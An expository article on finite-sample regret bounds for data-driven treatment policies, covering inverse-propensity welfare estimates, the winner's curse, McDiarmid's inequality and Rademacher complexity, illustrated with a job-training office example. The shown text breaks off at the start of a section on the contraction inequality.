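# Uniform finite-sample bounds on estimated policy welfare: Rademacher complexity, entropy integrals and concentration inequalities

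## Estimating welfare for many policies at once

A uniform finite-sample bound on policy welfare is a guarantee about estimates of how well people would fare under different rules for assigning a treatment. It is uniform because it covers every rule in a given set at once, and finite-sample because it holds at the actual number of observations, not just as that number grows without limit. Econometricians, statisticians and computer scientists use such bounds to show that a rule chosen using data will do nearly as well as the best rule in the set. Much of the mathematics comes from statistical learning theory, where researchers developed it for classifiers, which are functions that sort cases into categories.

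### Policies, welfare and regret

Consider an employment office that can offer applicants a training course. It knows each applicant's age and last year's earnings, which together form the characteristics X. Every applicant has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with the course, and Y(0), the outcome without it. Nobody ever observes both for the same person. A policy π is a function from characteristics to a treatment, with π(x) = 1 for "offer the course" and π(x) = 0 for "do not". One policy would be to offer the course to everyone under 40 who earned less than $15,000. Its welfare is the average outcome in the population if treatments follow the policy:

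W(π) = E[Y(π(X))].

An average can express many measures of welfare, because the office can choose almost any outcome to average. It can subtract the cost of the course from the outcome, or use a concave function of income so that a dollar counts for more when it goes to a poor person.

The office also has a policy class Π, the set of policies it may choose from. Law, ethics, politics or a need for simplicity may limit that set. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2018), in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice*, give the example of a school that awards scholarships by grade average and allows only cutoff rules. If the school also considers parental income, it might instead require that the grade cutoff rise with income. The rules that meet this requirement form a much larger class.

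If π* is the best policy in Π and π̂ is the policy the office picks from its data, the regret is W(π*) − W(π̂). Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage developed the underlying decision theory around 1950. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, introduced regret as the criterion for judging methods of treatment choice. A method should have low regret even in the least favorable population the assumptions allow. Manski analyzed rules that divide people into groups and give each group whichever treatment did better for it in an experiment, and derived a closed-form bound on their maximum regret.

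Finer groups allow better targeting but leave fewer people in each group to learn from. Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that if characteristics vary continuously and nothing restricts how treatment effects vary with them, a rule with the smallest possible worst-case regret ignores the data and assigns the treatment by coin flip (reviewed in Opocher, 2026, *Producing Policy Recommendations*). For example, at most one applicant in the sample earns exactly $14,312.07, and without further assumptions the other applicants provide no information about how the treatment affects someone with those earnings.

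Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, avoid this result by restricting the policy class and measuring regret against the best policy in that class, not against the best conceivable assignment. Their method, empirical welfare maximization (EWM), estimates the welfare of each policy in the class and picks the policy with the highest estimate. They illustrate it with data from the National JTPA Study, an experiment on job training in the United States. Low regret against this benchmark does not guarantee high welfare, because even the best policy in a class of very crude policies can have low welfare.

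### The inverse-propensity estimate

The data consist of n people drawn at random from the population that the policy will serve. For person i they record the characteristics Xᵢ, the treatment Dᵢ that the person received and the outcome Yᵢ. In the working version of their article, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017) make three assumptions about how the data arose:

- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same characteristics, the treatment received is independent of the potential outcomes. A randomized experiment secures this by design. In observational data nobody can test it, and it is often controversial.
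- Overlap: every propensity, meaning the probability that a person with given characteristics received a given treatment, is at least some η > 0.
- Bounded outcomes: all outcomes lie in a range of width M.

Suppose that the office knows the propensities, as it would after an experiment. Write p(d | x) for the probability that a person with characteristics x received treatment d. The inverse-propensity estimate of welfare is

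Ŵ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢ · 1{Dᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} / p(π(Xᵢ) | Xᵢ),

where 1{·} equals one if the statement in the braces is true and zero otherwise. The formula keeps only the people whose actual treatment happens to agree with the policy, and it gives each of them extra weight to stand in for similar people whose treatment did not agree. If a quarter of 30-year-olds with low earnings took the course, then under a policy that offers it to all of them, each one who took it counts four times.

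For a fixed policy this estimate is unbiased: its average over repeated samples equals W(π). Among people with characteristics x, the observed outcome Y is the potential outcome Y(π(x)) whenever D = π(x), so the numerator equals Y(π(x)) · 1{D = π(x)}. Unconfoundedness makes the two factors independent given x, so the numerator's mean given x is E[Y(π(x)) | X = x] times the propensity p(π(x) | x). Dividing by the propensity leaves E[Y(π(x)) | X = x], and averaging over x gives W(π). Overlap ensures that the propensity is never zero.

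The weights also set the size of the error. With outcomes between 0 and M, each term of the sum lies between 0 and M/η, so at η = 0.01 one person's outcome can be multiplied by 100. Less obviously, the estimate also depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. Adding a constant c to every outcome should raise every policy's welfare by c, but it raises Ŵ(π) by c times the average weight. That average is close to one but differs slightly between policies, so adding c can change which policy is chosen. Kitagawa and Tetenov suggest subtracting the sample mean from all outcomes first, which removes the dependence on c.

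An analyst could avoid the weights by predicting the missing outcomes with a statistical model and averaging the predictions, but this common practice can give badly wrong estimates. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 *Management Science* articles that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two relied on such predictions. They then simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The prediction-based methods still estimated employment gains of about 60%. Doubly robust scores, which combine predictions with weights, keep the protection that the weights give and become important when the propensities must be estimated.

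All numerical illustrations from here on use the same example. The office has data on 10,000 people and assigned the course by a fair coin, so every propensity is 1/2. Outcomes lie in [0, 1]; for example, the outcome could be 1 if a person is in work a year later and 0 if not. Each term of the estimate then lies in [0, 2], because it is twice the outcome for people whose coin flip gave them the assignment the policy would choose, and zero for everybody else. The office wants statements that hold with 95% confidence.

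### Why the winning estimate is too high

The proof of unbiasedness took π as fixed before the data came in. EWM picks π̂ because its estimate is high, and an estimate can be high through merit or through luck. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, call the resulting upward bias a winner's curse and show how to correct for it, with the selection of job-training programs as their illustration. A chain of three comparisons proves that the bias can never go the other way:

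E[Ŵ(π̂)] ≥ E[Ŵ(π*)] = W(π*) ≥ E[W(π̂)].

The left inequality holds because π̂ has the highest estimate in every sample. The equality holds because π* does not depend on the sample, and the right inequality holds because no policy in the class has higher welfare than π*. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the welfare of the best policy, which is at least as high as the average welfare the office will get from π̂.

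The bias is slight when the class is small. Suppose the course has no effect, half of people find work either way, and the office compares only "offer it to everyone" with "offer it to no one". Both policies have welfare 0.5, and the larger of the two estimates averages about 0.506. The bias becomes severe if the class has no limits. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describe a classifier that memorizes the label of every training point and gives the same default answer everywhere else. It makes no errors on the training data but misclassifies half of all new cases.

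A policy that memorizes the data can also have high estimated welfare but low true welfare. Suppose that 60% of people find work with the course and 40% without it, and that no two people share exact characteristics. A policy could assign everyone in the data who found work the treatment they received, assign everyone else in the data the opposite treatment, and offer nothing to anyone outside the data. Everyone who found work then received the treatment the policy assigns, so they count double in the estimate. About half of the sample found work, so the estimated welfare is about 1.0, the highest any policy can score on these data. The true welfare is 0.4, while offering the course to everyone would give 0.6, so the regret is 0.2 at any sample size.

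Sample splitting removes the bias from the reported welfare figure. The office picks the policy on one part of the data and estimates its welfare on the other, where the policy counts as fixed. This does not guarantee in advance that EWM will pick a good policy. If EWM picked the memorizing policy, the office would still have a bad policy, along with an unbiased estimate of its true welfare, 0.4.

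### The basic inequality

Such an assurance starts from an identity. Add and subtract the two estimates in the definition of regret:

W(π*) − W(π̂) = [W(π*) − Ŵ(π*)] + [Ŵ(π*) − Ŵ(π̂)] + [Ŵ(π̂) − W(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximizes the estimate. Dropping it gives the basic inequality:

W(π*) − W(π̂) ≤ [W(π*) − Ŵ(π*)] + [Ŵ(π̂) − W(π̂)].

Regret can therefore arise only if the data underestimate the welfare of the best policy, π*, or overestimate that of the chosen policy, π̂. The bracket with π* involves a single policy determined by the population, so ordinary statistics for a fixed policy can handle it. Its mean is zero, so expected regret is at most the mean of Ŵ(π̂) − W(π̂), which is the winner's curse. The bracket with π̂ is harder because any policy in the class might be chosen, and the way to control the error for the chosen policy is to control it for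 every policy in the class.

Each bracket is at most the uniform deviation, the largest gap |Ŵ(π) − W(π)| over all π in Π. Hence

W(π*) − W(π̂) ≤ 2 · sup |Ŵ(π) − W(π)|,

where sup, the supremum, is the maximum or, if there is no maximum, the smallest upper bound. Kitagawa and Tetenov build their analysis on this inequality. The argument uses nothing about welfare except that π̂ optimizes an estimate of it, so it carries over to other objectives. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026), for instance, opens the proof of its main theorem with the same step, for policies that minimize an estimate of worst-case regret. Everything that remains is about the size of the uniform deviation.

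### From one policy to a thousand

For a single fixed policy, Hoeffding's inequality gives the answer. It states that the average of n independent terms in [0, 1] differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Manski (1999) already used Hoeffding's result in the working version of his article to bound the welfare of treatment rules. In the running example the terms lie in [0, 2], so halve them, apply the inequality, and double the error again:

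P(|Ŵ(π) − W(π)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−nt²/2).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(2·ln(40)/10,000) ≈ 0.027. The office can therefore estimate the employment rate under any one policy to within 2.7 percentage points with at least 95% probability.

Now let the office choose among 20 age cutoffs and 50 earnings cutoffs, which makes 1,000 policies. Each policy has its own set of unlucky samples, those in which its estimate is off by more than 0.027. These sets can differ from policy to policy, so the chance that a sample is unlucky for at least one policy may be far above 5%, and a policy with a lucky overestimate is just the kind that EWM tends to pick. The union bound deals with this in the crudest possible way. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

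P(sup |Ŵ(π) − W(π)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·|Π|·exp(−nt²/2),

where |Π| is the number of policies. For 95% confidence over all 1,000 policies, each one may fail with probability at most 0.00005, and the error becomes t = √(2·ln(40,000)/10,000) ≈ 0.046.

Multiplying the number of policies by a thousand less than doubles the error, because the number of policies affects the error only through its logarithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this logarithmic term as the added error from searching over the class. With a million policies, the error would be 0.059.

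By the basic inequality, the regret of EWM over the 1,000 policies is at most 2 × 0.046 = 0.092 with 95% confidence. Bounding the two brackets separately, each with a failure probability of 2.5%, gives a tighter bound. This requires only the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which lacks the leading factor 2. The bracket with π* is then at most 0.027 and the bracket with π̂ at most 0.046, so regret is at most 0.073 with the same confidence.

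These figures are cautious. Suppose that the office sorts applicants into ten groups of equal size and decides separately for each group. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, almost the same number. With 500 people per treatment in each group, Manski's bound, in the form that Opocher gives, limits expected regret to about 0.019. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because Manski's bound concerns the average over samples rather than a 95% guarantee, and it applies to a comparison of group means. But it also uses the fact that the choice splits into ten separate decisions, which the union bound does not use.

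### Infinitely many policies

If the office can instead set the age and earnings cutoffs at any real numbers, |Π| is infinite and the union bound no longer gives a useful limit on the probability. The bound adds a separate term for every policy, even though earnings cutoffs of $15,000 and $15,000.01 will almost always treat the same people and so have the same estimate.

In a sample of 10,000 people, the cutoff policies can produce at most 10,001 × 10,001 different assignments, about 100 million, and the logarithm of that number is small. Replacing |Π| with this number requires further argument, though. Which policies coincide depends on who is in the sample, so a list with one policy per assignment depends on the data, and Hoeffding's inequality applies only to policies chosen independently of the data. Two policies that agree on everyone in the sample may also differ in true welfare, because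 they may treat people outside it differently.

No proof can work for every infinite class, as the memorizing policy shows. For classifiers, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) sets out the theorem that the uniform deviation shrinks to zero for every population if and only if the class has finite VC dimension, a measure of how many points the class can label in every possible way. The cutoff policies have finite VC dimension.

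The full proof for infinite classes fixes the argument in several steps. No single person can change the uniform deviation much, so the bounded-difference inequality shows that it stays close to its average, and only that average remains to be bounded. Comparing the sample with a second, imaginary one replaces the unknown true welfare with random plus and minus signs attached to the scores. The resulting average is the Rademacher complexity of the class. Once the data are held fixed and only the signs are random, policies can validly be grouped by how they treat the people in the sample. Chaining does this at many levels of fineness, approximating each policy by a sequence of increasingly close policies from finite lists. Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, apply Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound at each level to the small differences between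 successive approximations. Adding up the levels gives the entropy integral κ(Π), and for a class of VC dimension v the expected regret is at most a constant times (M/η)·√(v/n).

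## From the average worst error to a high-probability bound

Let G be the largest overestimate in the class, the supremum of Ŵ(π) − W(π) over all policies π in Π. The estimate for the policy that EWM picks is too high by at most G, so a bound on G also bounds the harder bracket of the basic inequality. The average of G across samples depends on the policy class and takes work to bound. It is much easier to bound how far G differs from that average in a particular sample, because replacing one person in a sample of 10,000 can't change G by much.

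### McDiarmid's inequality

Let f be any function of n independent observations. Suppose that replacing observation i with any other possible value, while the rest stay fixed, changes f by at most cᵢ. McDiarmid's inequality, also called the bounded-difference inequality, states that for every t > 0

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / S), where S = c₁² + … + cₙ².

Colin McDiarmid popularized the method in a 1989 survey, according to *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020). The function f does not have to be a sum or an average. When it is an average of n terms in [0, 1], each cᵢ equals 1/n and the result is the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. Applying the inequality to −f gives the same probability bound for deviations below the mean.

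The proof tracks the expected value of f as the observations become known one at a time. Before any are known it is E[f], and once all are known it is f itself. Let Uᵢ be the change at step i:

Uᵢ = E[f | first i observations] − E[f | first i − 1 observations].

The changes add up to f − E[f]. Each has mean zero given the earlier observations, a property that makes them martingale differences.

Independence limits how large each change can be. The later observations have the same distribution whatever value observation i takes, so the expected values of f for any two values of observation i average over the same continuations. For each continuation, the two values of f differ by at most cᵢ, so the expected values do too. Given the earlier observations, Uᵢ therefore lies in an interval of width cᵢ.

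Hoeffding's lemma bounds an exponential moment in terms of this width. If U has mean zero and lies in an interval of width c, then E[exp(λU)] ≤ exp(λ²c²/8) for every λ. The function log E[exp(λU)] and its first derivative in λ are both zero at λ = 0. The second derivative is the variance of U under a reweighted distribution on the same interval, which is at most c²/4 because the interval has width c. Integrating twice bounds the logarithm by λ²c²/8.

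The standard proof, which *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension* (2018) reproduces in an appendix, applies the lemma to the last change first and works backwards. The bounds multiply:

E[exp(λ(f − E[f]))] ≤ exp(λ²S/8).

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative variable reaches a given threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold. For λ > 0, this gives

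P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt + λ²S/8),

and the choice λ = 4t/S makes the right side smallest, at exp(−2t²/S).

A looser version of the argument uses only the fact that Uᵢ lies between −cᵢ and cᵢ, an interval twice as wide. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* points out that the exponent is then a quarter as large. The margin of error is therefore twice as large.

### One person's influence on the largest overestimate

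Each term of Ŵ(π) lies between 0 and M/η, so replacing one person moves Ŵ(π) by at most M/(ηn). The true welfare W(π) does not depend on the sample at all. Suppose that the replacement turns Ŵ into Ŵ′ and G into G′. For every policy in the class,

Ŵ′(π) − W(π) ≤ Ŵ(π) − W(π) + M/(ηn) ≤ G + M/(ηn).

Hence G′ ≤ G + M/(ηn), and exchanging the two samples gives G ≤ G′ + M/(ηn). The policy with the largest overestimate may differ between the two samples, but the size of that overestimate differs by at most M/(ηn).

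McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies with every cᵢ equal to M/(ηn), which makes S equal to M²/(η²n). Let δ be the probability of failure that the office will tolerate. Setting the bound equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ E[G] + (M/η)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

In the running example M/η is 2, so one person can move G by at most 0.0002. With δ = 0.05 the last term is 2·√(ln(20)/20,000) ≈ 0.0245. Because the observations are independent, their effects on G mostly cancel, so the relevant scale is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, rather than the 0.0002 × 10,000 = 2 that would be possible if all 10,000 people moved G in the same direction.

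Many papers need a bound on the uniform deviation, which covers underestimates as well. Dal Torrione, Park and Forastiere (2026), in *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference*, treat overestimates and underestimates separately and allow each a failure probability of δ/2. That replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and would raise the office's term from 0.0245 to 0.0272. Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, apply the inequality once, to the uniform deviation. They keep ln(1/δ), but they bound its mean by adding the bounds for the two directions, which doubles the part that depends on the class. Splitting δ gives a smaller bound for all but the smallest classes.

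### What confidence costs

The confidence term does not depend on the policy class. It is 0.0245 whether the office considers one policy, a thousand, or every pair of real-valued cutoffs. The class affects the bound only through E[G].

A small confidence term therefore doesn't show that the office can learn a good policy. The class of memorizing policies is an example. These policies set treatments for a finite list of people and offer nothing to anyone else. In the earlier example, the highest estimate among them was about 1.0, but all of them have a true welfare of 0.4. The largest overestimate is highly predictable but very large. It averages 0.6 and stays below about 0.616 in 95% of samples. McDiarmid's inequality gives a valid upper bound of 0.6245.

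The term grows slowly as the failure probability δ shrinks, because it depends on δ only through the square root of a logarithm. Cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises the term from 0.0245 to 0.0303, and cutting it to one in a million raises the term to 0.0526. Halving the term at a given δ takes four times as many people.

Separating confidence from complexity loosens the bound when the class is a short list. For a finite class, Hoeffding's lemma also gives E[G] ≤ (M/η)·√(ln|Π|/(2n)), or about 0.037 for 1,000 policies. Adding the deviation term of 0.0245 gives 0.062, while the union bound alone limits G to 0.045 with the same confidence. The union bound is tighter because it puts ln|Π| and ln(1/δ) under one square root, and the square root of a sum is smaller than the sum of the square roots. However, the union bound doesn't cover infinite classes, while the split works whenever some other argument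 can bound E[G].

The same reasoning yields a bound on regret. By the basic inequality, regret is at most G − [Ŵ(π*) − W(π*)]. The subtracted bracket has mean zero, so the whole expression has mean E[G], and one person can move it by at most 2M/(ηn). With probability at least 1 − δ,

W(π*) − W(π̂) ≤ E[G] + 2·(M/η)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For the office, regret is at most E[G] + 0.049 with 95% confidence, whatever the class.

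### Where the step fails

McDiarmid's inequality requires a finite limit on how much one person can change the estimate. If the outcome is uncapped annual earnings, replacing one applicant with a sufficiently rich one can raise an estimate by any amount. The office could cap recorded earnings, but it would then be maximizing average capped earnings. A cap of $100,000 gives a confidence term of about $2,450, and a cap of $1 million gives about $24,500 even if hardly any applicant earns that much, because the inequality uses the largest possible change. Talagrand's inequality depends mainly on the variance of the terms and can give a much tighter bound in such cases.

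Propensities near zero have the same effect, since dividing by them inflates the outcome. At η = 0.01, the office's term rises from 0.0245 to 1.22, which exceeds the whole range of outcomes and makes the bound uninformative. Restoring the original precision would take 2,500 times as many people, or 25 million.

Dependence between observations breaks a different step of the proof. Suppose the 10,000 applicants live in 2,500 households of four, and members of a household tend to find or lose work together. Learning one person's outcome then changes what to expect for the other three, so the change Uᵢ can exceed cᵢ. If the households are independent, the analyst can treat each one as a single observation, as Dal Torrione and colleagues do. One household can then move an estimate by 0.0008, and the confidence term doubles to 0.049. Data from adaptive experiments, in which earlier outcomes influence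 later treatments, require other inequalities.

### Stability of the chosen policy

McDiarmid's inequality holds for any function of the sample with bounded differences, and the true welfare of the policy that an algorithm returns is such a function too. Barnhard, Opocher and Singh (2026), in *Stable Policy Learning*, apply it there. Let β be the largest change in W(π̂) that replacing one person can cause in any possible sample. With every cᵢ equal to β, the inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

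regret ≤ expected regret + β·√(n·ln(1/δ)/2).

The last term vanishes in large samples only if β shrinks faster than 1/√n.

This condition is far more demanding than the one for G. Replacing one person in the sample changes an average of n bounded terms only slightly, so the bound on G holds even if the replacement leads EWM to choose a different policy. Here EWM may still choose a different policy, but the new policy's true welfare must be nearly the same as the old one's.

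EWM can violate the condition with only two policies. Suppose the office chooses between offering the course to everyone, with welfare 0.6, and offering it to no one, with welfare 0.4. In a sample where the two estimates almost tie, one person can change which policy EWM picks, and so change true welfare by 0.2. Such samples practically never occur with 10,000 people, but β must hold for every possible sample, so it equals 0.2 however large n is. The last term is then about 24.5, even though regret cannot exceed 0.2 and EWM almost always picks the better policy.

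Barnhard and colleagues propose policy-vote bagging, an algorithm that is stable by construction. It learns a yes-or-no treatment rule from every possible subsample of m people, then treats each applicant with probability equal to the share of rules that assign them treatment. Replacing one person affects only the subsamples that contain that person, a fraction m/n of the total. So β is at most m/n times the average absolute value of the conditional treatment effect, which is the average effect among people with the same characteristics. Treating applicants by simple majority vote instead could destroy this stability.

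Making a policy this stable can make it much less accurate. Suppose the average absolute effect is 0.2. With subsamples of 100 people, β is at most 0.002 and the last term is 0.245, still more than the largest possible regret. With subsamples of ten, the last term falls to 0.0245. But averaging the votes gives the same expected welfare as learning from one subsample, so the office would have the expected regret of a policy learned from ten people. Barnhard and colleagues acknowledge that their general theorem can be conservative. For policy-vote bagging, they prove a sharper bound on how much welfare varies across samples. This bound also accounts for how accurately each subsample estimates the treatment effects, and it makes larger subsamples workable.

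The stability theorem does not restrict the complexity of the policy class and requires only that average outcomes be finite, so it can cover uncapped earnings. It replaces the step from expected regret to the regret in a particular sample, but expected regret still needs its own bound. For example, an algorithm that ignores the data and never offers the course has β = 0, but its regret in the two-policy example is 0.2 in every sample. For EWM, expected regret is at most E[G], and bounding E[G] again depends on the richness of the class.

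## Rademacher complexity: measuring how well a class fits noise

E[G], the average size of the largest overestimate, involves the true welfare of every policy in the class, which nobody knows. Symmetrization bounds E[G] by a quantity that involves only the data and a set of coin flips.

### Two definitions

Write Zᵢ(π) for person i's term in the inverse-propensity estimate. Then Ŵ(π) is the average of Z₁(π), …, Zₙ(π), and each term lies between 0 and M/η. Let ε₁, …, εₙ be Rademacher variables, which are independent random signs that equal +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the policy class is

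R̂ = E_ε[ sup (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ Zᵢ(π) ],

where the supremum runs over all policies in Π and E_ε averages over the signs while the data stay fixed. The population Rademacher complexity R is the average of R̂ over samples.

For any fixed policy, the signed sum averages zero. For each draw of the signs, the supremum is the sum for the policy whose terms best match them. A class with one policy therefore has complexity zero, and adding policies can raise the complexity but not lower it.

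With two treatments there is a simpler form. Let Zᵢ(1) and Zᵢ(0) be person i's terms under "treat everyone" and "treat no one", and define the score Γᵢ = Zᵢ(1) − Zᵢ(0). In the running example, Γᵢ is 2Yᵢ for people who were offered the course and −2Yᵢ for the others. Since Zᵢ(π) = Zᵢ(0) + Γᵢπ(Xᵢ), only the second part depends on the policy, and Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan drop the first part from the objective altogether. It also drops out of the complexity, because its signed sum is the same for every policy and averages zero:

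R̂ = E_ε[ sup (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ Γᵢ π(Xᵢ) ].

### Symmetrization

The proof that E[G] ≤ 2R has four steps. First, imagine a second sample of n people from the same population, with terms Z′ᵢ(π). The estimate is unbiased, so W(π) is the mean of (1/n) Σᵢ Z′ᵢ(π). Writing E′ for the average over the second sample,

G = sup E′[ (1/n) Σᵢ (Zᵢ(π) − Z′ᵢ(π)) ].

Second, move the supremum inside the average. This can only increase the value, because a policy picked after seeing the second sample does at least as well as one picked before. Averaging over the first sample too gives

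E[G] ≤ E[ sup (1/n) Σᵢ (Zᵢ(π) − Z′ᵢ(π)) ].

Third, exchange people between the samples. Person i in the first sample and person i in the second are independent draws from the same population, so swapping them leaves all probabilities unchanged. The swap reverses the sign of the i-th difference. The right-hand side therefore has the same value for every pattern of signs, and also on average over random signs:

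E[ sup (1/n) Σᵢ (Zᵢ(π) − Z′ᵢ(π)) ] = E[ sup (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ(Zᵢ(π) − Z′ᵢ(π)) ].

Fourth, split the sum. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the last expression is at most

E[ sup (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ Zᵢ(π) ] + E[ sup (1/n) Σᵢ (−εᵢ) Z′ᵢ(π) ] = 2R.

Each part equals R, because −εᵢ has the same distribution as εᵢ and the second sample has the same distribution as the first. The same argument with the two samples swapped bounds the average of the largest underestimate by 2R.

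### The main theorem

Combining symmetrization with the bounded-difference step gives the central result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

Ŵ(π) − W(π) ≤ 2R + (M/η)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The expected regret of EWM is at most 2R, and with the same probability, its regret in a particular sample is at most 2R plus twice the confidence term.

R still depends on the unknown population, but R̂ does not. Replacing one person changes R̂, like G, by at most M/(ηn). The difference G − 2R̂ therefore changes by at most 3M/(ηn), and its mean, E[G] − 2R, is never positive. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

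G ≤ 2R̂ + 3·(M/η)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

*A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* (Maurer, 2016) states this theorem with ln(2/δ), which results from bounding G and R̂ separately and splitting the failure probability between them. For the office, the confidence term rises from 0.0245 to 0.073, or to 0.081 in Maurer's form. Using the data to measure complexity thus adds at least 0.049 to the confidence term, and it tightens the overall bound only if R̂ is smaller than the best available bound on R by more than half that amount.

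To compute R̂, the office can multiply the scores by random signs, run EWM on the result, record the highest value, and average over many draws. Each run must find the true maximum, because a fast search that sometimes misses the best policy would make the computed R̂ too small, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Analysts also use R̂ as a penalty when they choose between policy classes.

### Accuracy on coin-flip labels

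Athey and Wager (2018) note in *Efficient Policy Learning* that choosing a policy is equivalent to a weighted classification problem. Each person's label is the sign of Γᵢ, and their weight is its absolute value. EWM minimizes the total weight of mistakes, where a mistake is treating someone with a negative label or not treating someone with a positive one. Multiplying the scores by random signs turns the labels into coin flips, so R̂ measures how well the class can fit labels that contain no information.

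The connection is exact. Let A be the best weighted accuracy that any policy in the class achieves on the coin-flip labels, averaged over the flips. Then

R̂ = (average of |Γᵢ|) × (A − 1/2).

A single policy gets half the weight right on average, so its complexity is zero. The memorizing policies get all of it right. In the earlier example, half the sample found work, so the average of |Γᵢ| is about 1 and R̂ is about 0.5. The theorem then limits the largest overestimate to about 1.02, which is more than the range of outcomes.

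### With or without an absolute value

Some authors, including Zhang and Imai (2025) in *Individualized Policy Evaluation and Learning under Clustered Network Interference*, put an absolute value around the signed sum before taking the supremum. Dal Torrione and colleagues do not. The absolute value makes the bound cover both overestimates and underestimates, but the part of the estimate common to all policies no longer averages out. Zhang and Imai's bound on the complexity therefore contains an extra term of the form C/√n, where C is the largest possible size of a person's term. That extra term would be 0.02 for the office.

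Even a single policy has positive complexity under this definition, about 0.008 for the office if half of all people find work. Dal Torrione and colleagues relate the two versions by showing that the complexity with the absolute value is at most 2R plus the average absolute signed sum of any one policy in the class. Constants from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same definition.

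### A single cutoff

Suppose the office offers the course to everyone aged at least t, where t can be any real number, and no two people in the sample have the same recorded age. R̂ is computed with the data held fixed, so it depends only on the n + 1 assignments that these cutoffs produce in the sample: treat nobody, the oldest person, the two oldest, and so on.

Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of any finite list. Let a be a vector of n numbers from a list of N vectors, each of Euclidean length at most r. Then

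E_ε[ max (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ aᵢ ] ≤ r·√(2 ln N)/n.

For the proof, let m be the average over the signs of the maximum of Σᵢ εᵢaᵢ over the list. The exponential function is convex, so for any λ > 0, exp(λm) is at most the average of exp(λ·max). That average is at most the sum, over all a in the list, of the average of exp(λ Σᵢ εᵢaᵢ). Since εᵢaᵢ lies in an interval of width 2|aᵢ|, Hoeffding's lemma bounds each average in the sum by exp(λ²r²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives m ≤ (ln N)/λ + λr²/2. The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N)/r, where it equals r·√(2 ln N).

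Here the vectors have entries Γᵢπ(Xᵢ), which are at most 2 in size, so r is at most 2√n. With N = 10,001,

R̂ ≤ 2·√(2·ln(10,001)/10,000) ≈ 0.086,

and the theorem limits every overestimate to 2 × 0.086 + 0.0245 ≈ 0.196 with 95% confidence.

A direct argument gives a much better bound. If we list the people from oldest to youngest and let Sₖ be the sum of εᵢΓᵢ over the first k, then a cutoff that treats the k oldest has signed sum Sₖ. So nR̂ is the average of the maximum of S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ, with S₀ = 0. Given the data, this sequence is a random walk whose steps are equally likely to go up or down.

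Lévy's inequality says that for such a walk and every t > 0

P(max Sₖ ≥ t) ≤ 2·P(Sₙ ≥ t).

To see why, stop the walk when it first reaches t. The remaining steps are symmetric, so with probability at least 1/2 they do not take it lower. At least half of the walks that reach t therefore end at or above t. Integrating both sides over t shows that the average maximum is at most the average of |Sₙ|, which is at most the square root of the average of Sₙ². The latter is Σᵢ Γᵢ² ≤ 4n. Hence

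R̂ ≤ 2√n/n = 2/√n = 0.02.

The theorem now bounds every overestimate by 0.04 + 0.0245 = 0.0645, a third of the earlier bound. EWM's regret is at most 0.089 with the same confidence.

Part of the gap comes from how the lemma was applied. Subtracting 1/2 from π(x) leaves R̂ unchanged but halves the largest entries, which lowers Massart's figure to 0.043 and the deviation bound to 0.110. The rest of the gap arises because the lemma ignores how similar the policies are. Two neighboring cutoffs differ on a single person and so have almost the same signed sum, but the lemma would give the same answer for 10,001 unrelated vectors. Its bound therefore includes the factor √(ln(n + 1)), which grows with the sample. Without subtracting 1/2, the office would need about 250,000 people instead of 10,000 to bring 2R down to 0.04 using the lemma. Chaining takes the closeness of similar policies into account,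 even in classes that can't be analyzed as a random walk.

The direct bound of 0.04 is 3.5 times too large if the course has no effect and half of all people find work either way. The scores are then already symmetric around zero, so the estimates form a random walk without any added signs, and E[G] equals R. Both are about 0.011, so the winning cutoff has an average estimated welfare of 0.511, though every cutoff has a true welfare of 0.5. The factor of 3.5 is the product of 2 from symmetrization, 1.4 from assuming that every score has its largest possible size, and 1.25 from replacing the average of |Sₙ| with its root mean square.

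In such a sample R̂ would also be about 0.011, so the version of the theorem with the empirical complexity would give a bound of 0.096, which is worse than the 0.0645 available without looking at the data.

Small changes to the class affect the two methods differently. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's example of a threshold class allows cutoffs in both directions, so the office could also treat everyone below a given age. With the resulting 20,000 assignments and the original coding, Massart's bound rises only from 0.086 to 0.089. The direct argument must also bound a second walk, which starts with the youngest person, and simply adding the two bounds doubles the figure to 0.04.

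### Contraction

Often a person's term is a function of something simpler, such as the policy's decision. A function h is Lipschitz with constant L if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most L times that amount. Suppose that each policy π assigns person i a number uᵢ(π), and that h₁, …, hₙ are all Lipschitz with constant L. The contraction inequality states that

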